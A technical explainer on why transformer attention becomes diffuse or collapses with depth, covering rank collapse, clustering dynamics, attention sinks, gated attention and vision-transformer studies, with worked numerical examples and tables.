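Collapse can happen even when every token receives the same total attention. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, studied this case by requiring the columns of the attention matrix to sum to 1, as its rows already do. They derived a doubly exponential bound here too, though only for small attention scores. In transformers they trained, rank fell more slowly with this attention than with ordinary softmax.

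### Paths, skip connections and feed-forward blocks

To extend the result from one head to many, Dong and colleagues split the network into paths. A path picks one head in each layer, so a network with BERT-base's 12 layers of 12 heads has 12¹² paths, or about 9 trillion. Each layer sums its heads' outputs, so the network's output is the sum over all paths of

P_L ⋯ P₁ X W₁ ⋯ W_L

where P₁ is the map of the chosen head in layer 1 and W₁ combines that head's value and output matrices. Each path behaves like a network with one head per layer, and its rows converge at the rate above. Extra heads add more paths, but a sum of tables with identical rows also has identical rows. (Attention rollout multiplies maps in a similar way, so its results contract too.)

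A skip connection adds a layer's input back to its output, which creates the residual stream and lets a path bypass the layer. In the 12-by-12 network, one path now bypasses every layer and delivers the original tokens unchanged. Another 144 paths go through a single head, 9,504 go through two, and about 9 trillion go through a head in every layer.

With skip connections, collapse is avoidable but still possible. Dong and colleagues proved that infinitely many choices of weights keep the residual at its starting size or larger, however deep the network is. Their example sets all value weights to zero, which is trivial because attention then does nothing. They left open how much of the residual remains in a useful network.

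Dong and colleagues also tested which paths matter by training small transformers, with six layers and two or three heads per layer, and computing predictions from paths of one length at a time. Paths through one head reached accuracies above 80% at memorising random labels, 60% at sorting letters and 65% at finding the outer points of a cloud. Long paths did little better than guessing. The researchers conclude that a transformer acts like a collection of shallow networks. If that also holds for large language models, vectors in late layers may be less thoroughly mixed than the number of layers suggests. But these were toy tasks, and the models had learned to use all their paths together.

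When Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from BERT and two related models, ALBERT and XLNet, the residual quickly fell towards zero in all three. In the trained versions, the feed-forward blocks did not seem to help. This test may understate their effect, because without skip connections they received inputs unlike those in training.

In theory, feed-forward blocks slow the collapse. They multiply the base of the bound by λ, the largest factor by which a block can stretch the distance between two vectors. Since a feed-forward block handles each position separately, it can widen a small difference between tokens but can't create one between identical tokens. But stretching also makes the model more sensitive to small changes in its input.

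In a toy experiment, Dong and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to move two points along opposite arcs of a circle, then applied it repeatedly. Without skip connections or feed-forward blocks, the points converged. Adding either one stopped or greatly slowed this. Widening the vectors from 32 to 128 numbers also slowed the convergence until it was hardly visible, so the effect of depth depends on width too.

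### Masks, normalisation and the start of training

Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation plays no role in rank collapse, because rescaling can't raise the rank of a table. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) refuted this. With layer normalisation, tokens still converge exponentially for some value matrices. For others, they can settle into arrangements of any rank, according to the summary of the result in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (Kalvakolanu, 2026).

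Wu and colleagues proved that pure attention still collapses exponentially with a mask, such as the one that stops a decoder from attending to later tokens. They also proved that masks limiting each token to a few others, or to its neighbours, can slow the collapse.

Collapse is a particular danger before training. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) reports a correlation of about 1 between tokens after just 12 layers of an untrained transformer. *Signal Propagation in Transformers* (Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues, 2022) showed that this hinders learning because the gradients of the query and key weights vanish. When all tokens are alike, a head's output is the same wherever it attends, so training has no gradient with which to change its attention.

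Both groups prevent this by shrinking what each block adds to the residual stream in deeper models. *Transformers Get Stable* multiplies each addition by 1/√N, where I take N to be the number of layers in the example here. It also reports that dropout, which randomly zeroes some values during training, prevents collapse.

With N = 12, the mean in the three-token example grows by a factor of 1.29 per layer instead of 2. After 12 layers, the relative differences are about 1/21 of their original size, instead of 1/4096.

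### Clusters on the way to collapse

These results describe where tokens end up, but a real model stops after a few dozen layers. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers*, studied what happens along the way. They treat depth as time and tokens as particles that move on the surface of a sphere, because normalisation gives all vectors the same length. In the simplest version, the query, key and value matrices change nothing, and token i moves according to

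dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ), with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(s xᵢ·xⱼ)

Here aᵢⱼ is the attention weight, s sets how sharp attention is, and Pᵢ removes any movement off the sphere. The model includes the skip connection, since each layer moves a token from its current position rather than replacing it.

A token attends most to the tokens closest to it, so neighbours gather first. In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly until only one remains.

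Tokens in the same cluster have nearly the same key, so they receive nearly equal weights. If attention is sharp, little weight goes to other clusters. Twelve tokens in three clusters of four would therefore produce a map of three blocks, with a row entropy near ln 4, or 1.39 nats, compared with 2.48 nats if attention were spread evenly over all 12. This is a theoretical reason to expect grouped attention at realistic depths and evenly diffuse attention only at the very end.

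Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, proved that the clusters can last a long time. If n tokens start in well-separated groups, they stay there until at least

T = (ε/n) · e^((1 − α)s)

where ε measures how wide the groups are and α is the highest cosine similarity between tokens from different groups. The waiting time grows exponentially with the sharpness of attention, and it is longer when the groups are further apart. In a simulation with five tokens and s = 4, two clusters formed by about time 9 and lasted until about time 356. If one unit of time stands for one layer, as in the usual conversion, the final merger lies far beyond the depth of any ordinary model.

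The 2023 *Perspective* also includes a test on ALBERT, a variant of BERT that uses the same weights in every layer, as the theory assumes. For one paragraph from Wikipedia, the similarity between pairs of tokens moved towards 1 over the model's 24 layers. Running the same layer 48 times strengthened the clustering. This is a rare case in which only depth changes, but it covers a single text, and ALBERT was not trained to run with 48 layers.

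### Leaders, and the causal version

Clusters can also form around a few tokens that the others attend to. Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) call these tokens leaders in *The Emergence of Clusters in Self-Attention Dynamics*. Suppose four tokens are the numbers −2, −1, 1 and 3, and each token's query, key and value equal its number. The score between two tokens is their product, which gives this first attention map, rounded:

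| Attending token | Weight on −2 | Weight on −1 | Weight on 1 | Weight on 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Negative tokens attend mostly to the token at −2, and positive tokens to the one at 3. With a residual stream, the tokens then move outwards from −2, −1, 1 and 3 to about −3.9, −2.6, 3.7 and 6.0. Larger magnitudes produce larger scores, so the next attention map is sharper. The token that started at −1 now puts 0.96 of its attention weight on the one that started at −2, and the token that started at 1 puts more than 0.99 on the one that started at 3.

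Geshkovski and colleagues proved that when tokens are single numbers and the weights are positive, the attention map converges to one in which every row, except at most one, puts all its weight on a single token. At most three tokens receive this attention. The resulting map is grouped and concentrated, but it has stripes instead of even blocks. The proof doesn't cover longer vectors, though their simulations suggest that the result often still holds.

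In decoders, the first token can attend only to itself, so no other token affects it. Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet proved in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking* (2024) that if the value matrix leaves vectors unchanged, the other tokens' vectors converge to the first token's from almost every starting arrangement, whatever the query and key matrices are. This happens even if the heads don't attend to the first token much.

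The collapse takes a long time. In a simulation by Karagodin and colleagues, 200 tokens formed seven clusters by time 150, and the clusters had barely moved by time 500.

For other value matrices, they conjectured that tokens end up at two opposite points along the direction that the matrix stretches most. *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves much of this conjecture for matrices whose largest eigenvalue, the factor by which they stretch that direction, is positive, and shows that it generally fails otherwise. The proof lets the weights change from layer to layer, as they do in most models, but requires the value matrix to be symmetric and to keep the same eigenvectors in every layer.

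These proofs also assume infinite depth and leave out the feed-forward blocks and multiple heads per layer that real transformers have. Because the theory varies only depth, it can't show whether adding heads would produce more clusters or fewer.

### Inducing collapse in small models

In *Force without transmission*, Hofmann and Mäder (2026) produced rank collapse on purpose and measured the attention maps. They trained small decoders with 12 or 24 layers, all with a width of 128 and four heads per layer, so the architectures differed only in depth. After 1,500 training steps, they gradually weakened the skip connections to 2% of their normal strength.

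In the collapsed networks, attention entropy was 0.94 to 0.99 of its maximum, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. For a row over 256 tokens, that is equivalent to spreading attention evenly over 184 to 242 tokens in the collapsed networks and 37 to 46 in the healthy ones. The theory predicts this almost uniform attention. The collapsed networks' predictions were about as good as guesses based only on how common each token is.

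Greater depth made the networks slightly more fragile. When Hofmann and Mäder weakened the skip connections to 3%, all the 12-layer networks kept their rank, but two of the three 24-layer networks lost it, one only briefly. This is weak evidence because they tested so few networks.

Neither further training nor extra loss terms that reward differences between tokens repaired the settled collapses. The query and key weights received almost no gradient, as Noci and colleagues had derived for untrained models. Only restoring the skip connections worked. When Hofmann and Mäder raised the connections' strength gradually, all 18 networks recovered their rank, the 12-layer ones at between 25% and 100% of full strength and the 24-layer ones only at 100%. Raising it in one jump could work at lower strengths, with seven of eight networks recovering at 30%, including four of the five with 24 layers,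 and all eight at 60%. Only two of eight recovered at 10%, although the collapse had begun at just 2% to 3%. The networks that recovered their rank still had a higher loss than healthy ones.

The experiment shows what a collapsed model looks like and how hard it is to produce one. With the skip connections intact, neither stronger weight decay nor larger initial weights caused a collapse, but a burst of very high learning rate did lower the rank. All eight networks recovered without help after a burst at 16 times the normal rate, but none recovered within the time allowed after a burst at 32 times the normal rate.

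### Do trained transformers oversmooth?

Researchers call it oversmoothing when tokens grow more alike with depth, whether or not they fully collapse. One argument that oversmoothing is unavoidable is that attention acts as a low-pass filter, which keeps what tokens have in common and removes their differences. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022), a study of image models, proves that multiplying any number of softmax attention maps together also gives a low-pass filter.

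*Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) disputes that this applies to whole transformers. It reports that tokens grow more similar in some cases, but not inevitably, even in existing pretrained models. Whether they do depends on the eigenvalues of the value and projection weights, which transform the average a head computes.

Suppose the head in the three-token example multiplies the average by −0.5 before adding it to the residual stream. The tokens 0, 3 and 6 become −1.5, 1.5 and 4.5. They are still 3 apart, but their mean has halved, so the gaps between them are larger relative to the mean. The attention map is perfectly even in both versions of the example, so a diffuse map alone can't show that a layer is making tokens more alike. Trained models also contain heads of this kind. Karagodin and colleagues found heads in ALBERT whose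 value matrices have only negative leading eigenvalues, and in their mathematical model such matrices push tokens apart.

This doesn't contradict Dong and colleagues' theorem, which covers networks without skip connections. It is still unclear how similar tokens become in trained models, and measurements vary. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained a 24-layer GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In layers 12 and 24, the most common cosine similarity between tokens was 1. Similarities were much lower in a version with modern Hopfield attention, which carries a running average of attention scores from layer to layer. That version also predicted text better, but it changes the strength of the skip connections too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of carrying the scores forward.

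Kalvakolanu measured a mean similarity of only 0.607 in layer 8 of the pretrained 12-layer GPT-2, on a small set of sentences. The two models differ in depth, width and training data, so the gap can't be attributed to depth.

Tokens can also become highly similar while still differing by as much as before, because they share a large common component, like the 12,288 in the first example. A component that all keys share adds the same amount to every score in a row, which the softmax cancels. A head with large enough query and key weights can therefore still produce a sharp map from very similar tokens.

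Attention maps are evidence against full collapse in trained language models. A collapsed model would spread its attention almost evenly across tokens in its last layers, but OPT-1.3B's attention narrows to the equivalent of about two tokens near the output. Some of that narrowing may come from attention sinks, which could slow the mixing of tokens.

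## Why do large language models attend so heavily to the first token?

In a map with an attention sink, the first column is bright and the rest is nearly dark, because almost every token puts most of its weight on the first one. That token is often just a start-of-text marker with no meaning of its own. The best-supported explanation is that the softmax forces every head to put its weight somewhere, and weight on the first token has almost no effect. Larger models tend to have more sinks, but it's unclear how much of this is due to depth.

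The usual measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For each head, they average the first column of the map:

α = (a₁₁ + a₂₁ + … + a_T1) / T

Here aᵢ₁ is the weight that token i puts on the first token, and T is the number of tokens, usually 64. The sink rate is the share of the model's heads for which α exceeds 0.3. A decoder head that spread its attention evenly over 64 tokens would have an α of 0.07, so a head above 0.3 clearly favours the first token.

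The sink rate is the share of heads whose α exceeds a threshold, so a head with an α of 0.31 can count as much as one with 0.99. The rate also depends heavily on the threshold. Gu and colleagues measured a rate of 99% for Llama-3-8B. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8 and measured 46% for Llama-3.1-8B, a later model of the same size.

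### How a head does almost nothing

A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, and the first token's value vectors are unusually short. Gu and colleagues found this in Llama-3-8B and in models from four other families. Suppose the first token is a start marker whose value vector has length 0.1, and the value vector of "Cats" has length 2. If a row of the attention map puts 0.9 on the marker and 0.1 on "Cats", the marker contributes a vector of length 0.09 and "Cats" one of length 0.2, even though the marker gets nine times the weight. If all the weight goes to the marker, the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream, which researchers call a no-op.

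The first token's keys are also short, which tends to lower its attention scores, but they point in nearly the same direction as the other tokens' queries. In Llama-3-8B, this alignment more than makes up for their length. The first token is also a convenient target because every later token can attend to it. It can attend only to itself, so if every text starts with the same marker, the marker's keys and values never change and work like constants built into the model.

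Barbero and colleagues describe a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a decoder from Google, that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the marker has the shortest, so the head makes a large change in the first case and a very small one in the second. They compare this behavior to an if-else statement. Most rows of the head's map show only that the condition was not met. Clark and colleagues suspected something similar about BERT's attention to separators.

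Some researchers dispute that sinks are inert. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink carries global information that affects the output.

### Do sinks slow down mixing?

A head that attends mostly to the first token can add almost nothing to its output, because that token's value vector is short. Barbero and colleagues argue that this helps the model by preventing too much mixing between tokens. Stacked attention layers tend to make tokens more alike, with rank collapse as the extreme case, and a head that attends to the first token barely contributes to this.

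Their argument rests on a bound on sensitivity, which is how much the vector of token j after L layers changes when the input vector of token i changes slightly:

‖∂vⱼ⁽ᴸ⁾ / ∂vᵢ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ ā⁽ᴸ⁾(j, k_L−1) · … · ā⁽¹⁾(k₁, i)

The sum runs over all paths from i to j that pass through one token per layer. For each step, ā is the sum of the attention weights of all H heads in that layer, plus 1 if the path stays at the same token, because the skip connection carries the vector forward. (The theorem gives 1/H for this term, but the proof adds 1/H for each head, which sums to 1.) C limits how much a layer can amplify a change.

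Each additional layer adds a factor to every path, more heads make the factors larger, and a longer context gives paths more tokens to pass through. Barbero and colleagues therefore expect stronger attention sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

Heavy attention to the first token weakens long paths between tokens the most, and deep models have more of those paths. For example, when a model with one head per layer reads a start marker followed by "Cats chase small birds", a change to "chase" can reach "birds" through "small" in two layers. If each token spreads its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it, "small" gives 0.25 of its attention to "chase" and "birds" gives 0.2 to "small", so this path contributes 0.05. If each word instead gives 0.9 to the marker and splits the rest evenly, the two weights fall to 0.033 and 0.025, and the path contributes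 0.0008, one-sixtieth as much. The direct weight from "birds" to "chase" falls only eightfold, from 0.2 to 0.025.

The bound only partly supports the argument. Because every row sums to 1, the bounds for all starting tokens i add up to (C(H + 1))ᴸ for a given j, whatever the maps look like. A sink shifts this total to the first token without reducing it, which is harmless if that token is always the same. The total grows with depth and head count but not with context length, since longer rows spread the same weight over more tokens. The total is also only an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although they too depend on the input.

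Barbero and colleagues tested the idea on Gemma 7B with a paragraph about Shakespeare. They changed "greatest" to "best" and tracked how far the change spread through the tokens and layers. When they left out the start marker, the change spread much further, and the attention maps of the four heads they show became much smoother. In a separate test with addition problems, leaving out the marker made the final token vectors more alike, and the effect grew with problem length.

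These results fit the theory, but removing the marker may have damaged the model in other ways. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start marker, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, which means the models had largely stopped working. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, the smoother maps could reflect a broken model rather than normal attention without a sink.

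### Do depth and head count strengthen sinks?

Barbero and colleagues compared three Llama 3.1 models on 170 texts, counting heads with an α above 0.8.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Sink rate at 0.8 (%) | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 45.97 | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 73.49 | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 128 | 78.29 | about 3,500 |

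The sink rate rises with size, as they predicted. But depth, width and head count all grow together in this family, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them matters. Larger models also have more heads without a strong sink (last column). The 405B model has over six times as many of these active heads to read as the 8B model, even though they make up a smaller share of its heads.

The paper gives a figure of about 80% for two different quantities. Its introduction says that almost 80% of *attention* in the 405B model goes to the start marker for a typical prompt, citing section 4.2. That section reports that 78.29% of *heads* have strong sinks. If those heads put more than 0.8 of their weight on the marker, its share of all attention could be anywhere from 63% to 96%. The introduction's figure is therefore plausible, but section 4.2 doesn't establish it.

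Other families show a weaker trend. At the 0.3 threshold, Gu and colleagues found that larger models had clearly more sinks only in the Pythia family. Llama-2-13B, with 40 layers, had a slightly lower sink rate (91.7%) than Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers (92.5%), but rates this close to 100% leave little room for an increase.

Barbero and colleagues list depth among the influences on sinks in their abstract, but they did not train models that differ only in depth. They trained models of about 120 million parameters at different context lengths, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Sinks were almost absent at a context length of 128 tokens and became much more common at longer ones, while the loss stayed similar. This is good evidence that context length affects sinks, although the bound supports this effect less than it supports the other factors.

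Gu and colleagues varied the number of heads in models with 10 layers and a fixed width of 768, so the dimension of each head shrank as they added heads.

| Heads per layer | Head dimension | Sink rate at 0.3 (%) | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 768 | 19.50 | 3.78 |
| 2 | 384 | 12.95 | 3.76 |
| 4 | 192 | 10.68 | 3.74 |
| 8 | 96 | 18.18 | 3.73 |

The sink rate falls and then rises again, so more heads don't consistently mean more sinks at this size. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) names the dimensionality of the attention space as a main driver of sinks, along with the context lengths used in training, so head count and head dimension could have opposing effects that cancel out. Separating these effects would require varying head count and head dimension independently.

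### Training conditions and the softmax

Training can change the sink rate far more than head count did in these experiments. Gu and colleagues trained the same model, with 10 layers of 8 heads, at two learning rates. The sink rate was 32% at the higher learning rate, but only 6% when they made the learning rate eight times lower and trained for four times as many steps. The second model had a slightly lower loss (3.67 against 3.70), so a model of this depth doesn't need many sinks to predict text well. Sinks also disappeared when the researchers trained on too little data. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) removed almost all of the sink from a very small model by changing only its training objective (*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*).

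Heads seem to need a key that attracts attention and a value that adds nothing. Gu and colleagues tested this by giving each head an extra learned key, called a key bias, with a value vector of zero. After training, 73% of heads had their sink on the extra key and none had it on the first token, while the loss hardly changed. When the researchers fixed the extra value vector at a larger length, the sink moved back towards the first token.

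They also replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which sets each weight between 0 and 1 without requiring the row to sum to 1. A head can then give every token a weight near zero. In models with a billion parameters, this cut the sink rate from 45% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In the small models, sinks returned when the researchers divided the sigmoid weights by their total, so the requirement that rows sum to 1 seems to be responsible. It may not be the only cause, because *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports first-token sinks in Mamba, a type of network without softmax attention.

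This explanation is compatible with the one about mixing. The softmax explains why an idle head needs a token to attend to, and the danger of mixing too much could explain why so many heads are idle. Models with key biases or sigmoid attention show that a model can limit mixing without a first-token sink. Their success doesn't count against Barbero and colleagues' explanation, because these models can still switch heads off.

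A third explanation is that massive activations cause sinks. These are extremely large values in a few entries of a token's vector. According to Sun and colleagues, one or two early blocks add these values to the residual stream, and blocks near the output cancel them. In between, normalisation divides each vector by its overall size. The large values dominate that size, so the other entries end up close to zero. The normalised vector is then nearly the same whatever the token was, which makes it a good basis for a constant key. But sinks can exist without massive activations. Sun and colleagues changed the normalisation, which suppressed the activations but left the sinks, and Gu and colleagues' models with key biases had sinks but no massive activations.

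### Gated attention

If a head attends to a sink because it has no other way to do nothing, an off switch should make the sink unnecessary. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, which the model computes from the vector of the attending token x:

gated output = output × sigmoid(xW)

W is a learned matrix. They compared several versions in a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

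| Gate | Attention on first token (%) | Largest activation (mean over layers) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| Separate gate for each entry of each head's output | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| One gate per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| Same gates for all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| Gate on the value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| Separate gates that can't go below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

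These percentages are shares of attention, not sink rates. In one layer, the share fell from 83% to 4%.

A gate that can't close leaves the sink almost intact, so gating removes the sink by letting the model switch a head off, not just by adding parameters. Sharing gates across heads leaves much of the sink in place, presumably because heads need to switch off at different times. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that a head attends to, so it can't switch the head off for only some of the attending tokens. It removes most of the massive activations but leaves 29.7% of attention on the first token, which is further evidence that the sink can persist without massive activations.

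Rizwan and colleagues report that Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, also uses this kind of gate. They couldn't reproduce the gate's effect on attention sinks in models with about a million parameters, but those models are some 15,000 times smaller than the one Qiu and colleagues studied.

### Reading a map with a sink

An attention sink can make entropy low even when the remaining attention is diffuse. If a row over 64 tokens puts 0.9 of its weight on the first token and spreads the rest evenly over the other 63, its entropy is only 0.74 nats. Dangal and Shakya measured an entropy of 0.79 nats near the output of OPT-1.3B, which could therefore come from a sharp focus on two informative tokens or from a sink with diffuse attention over the other tokens.

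The same problem affects comparisons between models of different sizes, since a larger model's maps can have lower average entropy simply because more of its heads have sinks.

Dropping the first column and rescaling the rest, as Vig and Belinkov did, shows where the remaining weight goes, but not whether that weight affects the head's output. In the earlier example, the 0.1 on "Cats" had more effect than the 0.9 on the marker. In another head, the remaining weight may be too small to have any effect. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs the lengths of the value vectors as well as the map.

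Gated models have cleaner attention maps, but their maps don't show which heads are idle. In an ungated model, a bright first column suggests that a head is doing little. In a gated model, a head can have a sharp, plausible pattern over meaningful words while its gate is almost closed, so almost none of its output reaches the residual stream.

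## Do vision transformers and other architectures show the same effect of depth?

Vision transformers trained to classify labelled images best fit the common claim that attention grows more diffuse with depth. Their later attention maps tend to be broad and similar to one another, and adding layers makes more of the maps similar. But this depends on training as well as architecture. A model with the same number of layers and heads, trained to fill in hidden patches of an image, keeps both narrow and broad heads through its last layer.

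Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches and treat each patch as a token. Most also add a class token, whose final vector the model uses to classify the whole picture. Every token can attend to every other, as in BERT.

### DeepViT: changing only the number of layers

*DeepViT* (Zhou, Kang and colleagues, 2021) trained image transformers with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. All had a width of 384 and 12 heads per layer, so this is one of the few experiments that isolate depth. Accuracy rose from 77.9% with 12 layers to 79.4% with 24, then fell to 79.3% with 32.

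To find out whether the maps had stopped changing from layer to layer, they compared the same head in two layers, p and q:

similarity = (a_p · a_q) / (‖a_p‖ ‖a_q‖)

Here a_p is one column of the head's map in layer p, containing the weights that all tokens put on a given token, and a_q is the same column in layer q. For an image split into four patches, the columns (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.97, 0.01, 0.01) have a similarity of 0.02. A column of 0.1s and a column of 0.4s have a similarity of 1, because the measure ignores the overall size of the weights.

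In the 32-layer model, more than 90% of the columns in the attention maps had a similarity above the chosen threshold after layer 17. In the maps that Zhou and colleagues plotted, patches in the early layers attend to their neighbours, and the range widens with depth until the maps are nearly uniform. The deep maps are therefore diffuse as well as similar to one another.

| Layers | Layers with similar maps | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy with re-mixed maps (%) |
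|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 | 78.9 | 79.1 |
| 24 | 11 | 79.4 | 80.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 79.3 | 80.9 |

Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers raised the number of layers with distinct maps only from 11 to 16. The last 15 layers of the 32-layer model could reuse the maps of an earlier layer with no loss of accuracy. In the 24-layer model, reusing maps in the last 11 layers lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so the small differences between its maps still contributed to accuracy.

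The remedy, which Zhou and colleagues call Re-attention, relies on differences between heads. Within a layer, less than 30% of the maps were similar across heads. (This fits poorly with the nearly uniform plots, since any two even maps have a similarity of 1, so the deep maps can't all have been quite even.) Re-attention replaces each head's map with a learned mixture of all 12 maps in the layer:

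output = Norm(Θᵀ A) V

A holds the 12 maps, Θ is a 12-by-12 matrix of mixing weights, and Norm rescales the result. No layers counted as similar after this change, and the 32-layer model gained 1.6 points. But the new maps are harder to read, because each one blends several heads and the formula doesn't guarantee that a map's weights are positive or that its rows sum to 1.

Zhou and colleagues blame the similar maps for the stalled accuracy, but their other experiments suggest that making the maps differ is not enough to fix it. Randomly dropping attention weights during training halved the number of similar layers, from 16 to 8, but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. Making the softmax progressively sharper in deeper layers reduced the number to 13 and lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. In the dropping experiment, the token vectors of different layers stayed similar even though the maps did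 not.

Zhou and colleagues also varied the width of 12-layer models and found fewer similar maps as they increased it from 256 to 768. Maps in wider 32-layer models may therefore become alike at a different layer than in their 32-layer model.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* offers a mathematical explanation. It splits the token vectors into their mean (the zero-frequency part of the signal) and everything else, which it calls the high-frequency part. The high-frequency part is much like the residual in Dong and colleagues' theorem. A low-pass filter here is an operation that leaves only the mean when repeated often enough.

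A softmax attention map shrinks the differences between tokens because its weights are all positive and each row sums to 1. Each output is therefore a weighted average of the tokens. Unless the tokens are all equal, every average lies strictly between the smallest and the largest, so the range shrinks each time. This holds however the head computes its scores.

The speed is less certain. For n tokens and scores no larger than α in size, the paper proves that one head changes the size of the high-frequency part by a factor of at most

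√(n e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + n − 1)) · ‖W_V‖

where ‖W_V‖ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. The square root is never below 1, so the bound guarantees shrinking only if the value matrix shrinks vectors enough. With 196 patches and α = 1, the root is about 2.7, and ‖W_V‖ would have to be below 0.37. Extra heads raise the bound further but, as with Dong and colleagues' theorem, this doesn't show that they slow the smoothing.

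According to the paper, skip connections keep the high-frequency part from vanishing, but it still shrinks relative to the mean. Dovonon and colleagues dispute that this shrinking is inevitable.

One of the paper's two remedies, AttnScale, changes the maps directly. It subtracts an even map from each attention map, multiplies what remains by 1 + ω, and adds the even map back. Each head in each layer learns its own ω. With ω = 1, the row 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 becomes 0.55, 0.35, 0.15, −0.05. The row is sharper and still sums to 1, but its last weight is negative, so we can no longer read that weight as a share of attention. The two remedies improved the accuracy of DeiT, a family of image classifiers, by up to 1.1 points.

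Measurements on trained models partly support the theory. Lee, Hur and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Token Reduction for Efficient Vision Transformer*, found that the high-frequency part of the token vectors shrinks with depth, and more so in the original vision transformer (ViT) than in DeiT. They attribute the difference to DeiT's training, which alters the training images more heavily and randomly skips parts of the network. When they discarded the tokens that contribute most to the high-frequency part, accuracy fell to nearly 20%, so the models still depend on what remains of it. These results concern token vectors, so they don't show how diffuse the attention maps are.

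### VGGT: the same areas for every token

VGGT is a transformer that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes and camera positions from up to several hundred pictures. Some of its attention blocks work within one picture and others across all of them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Mechanism of Attention Collapse in VGGT from a Dynamics Perspective*, compared heatmaps from block 0 to block 23. Heads in the early blocks respond to distinct regions of the scene, but in the deep blocks all tokens attend to nearly the same areas.

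Li and colleagues report that the rows of the deep heatmaps are alike for different queries. They describe these maps as almost uniform, but attention could still be concentrated, with every token attending to the same few patches.

Their entropy figures don't settle this, because the figures are based on the map's singular values, which reflect how many independent patterns its rows contain. A map with identical rows scores 0 whether those rows spread attention evenly or concentrate it. A map in which each token attends only to itself gets the highest score, even though every row has an entropy of 0.

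The figures also compare degrees of token merging rather than layers. The effective number of patterns rises from 90 when the model merges fewer similar tokens to 228 when it merges more. The evidence on depth comes from the heatmaps of selected tokens.

Li and colleagues' theory predicts a collapse with depth, but it leaves out skip connections and normalisation. It also conflicts with their report that the collapse gets worse on longer inputs, because in their formula the rank of the maps falls more slowly when there are more tokens.

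### Attention distance and the training objective

Researchers measure attention distance in images across the picture instead of along the text. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2022) measured it in six models of the same design (ViT-B/16), each with 12 layers of 12 heads. Because depth and head count are fixed, differences between the models come from training, which includes both the data and the objective.

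Two of the models learned from labels or captions. Two others, DINO and MoCo, learned to give matching outputs for altered views of the same picture. DINO does this by self-distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output of a teacher network. The last two, MAE and BEiT, learned to fill in hidden parts of pictures.

All six image models have many long-range heads in the first layers and shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6, much like GPT-2 small. In the last layers, the models trained on labels, captions or matching views have only long-range heads, while MAE and BEiT still have a mixture of short-range and long-range heads.

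Heads with similar attention distances can have very different maps. In the later layers of DINO and MoCo, attention from the class token tends to fall on the main object. In the models trained on labels and captions, it falls on scattered patches with no apparent spatial meaning, and similar patterns recur across heads and layers. The overlap between these maps and the outlines of objects drops around the middle of the network. The token vectors keep improving in these layers even as the maps become harder to interpret.

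Walmer and colleagues also found heads in all six models that attend to a patch at a fixed offset, such as the one directly above. These are the image counterparts of BERT's previous-token heads. They may help a model detect how two features are arranged, which a head that attends equally in all directions can't do.

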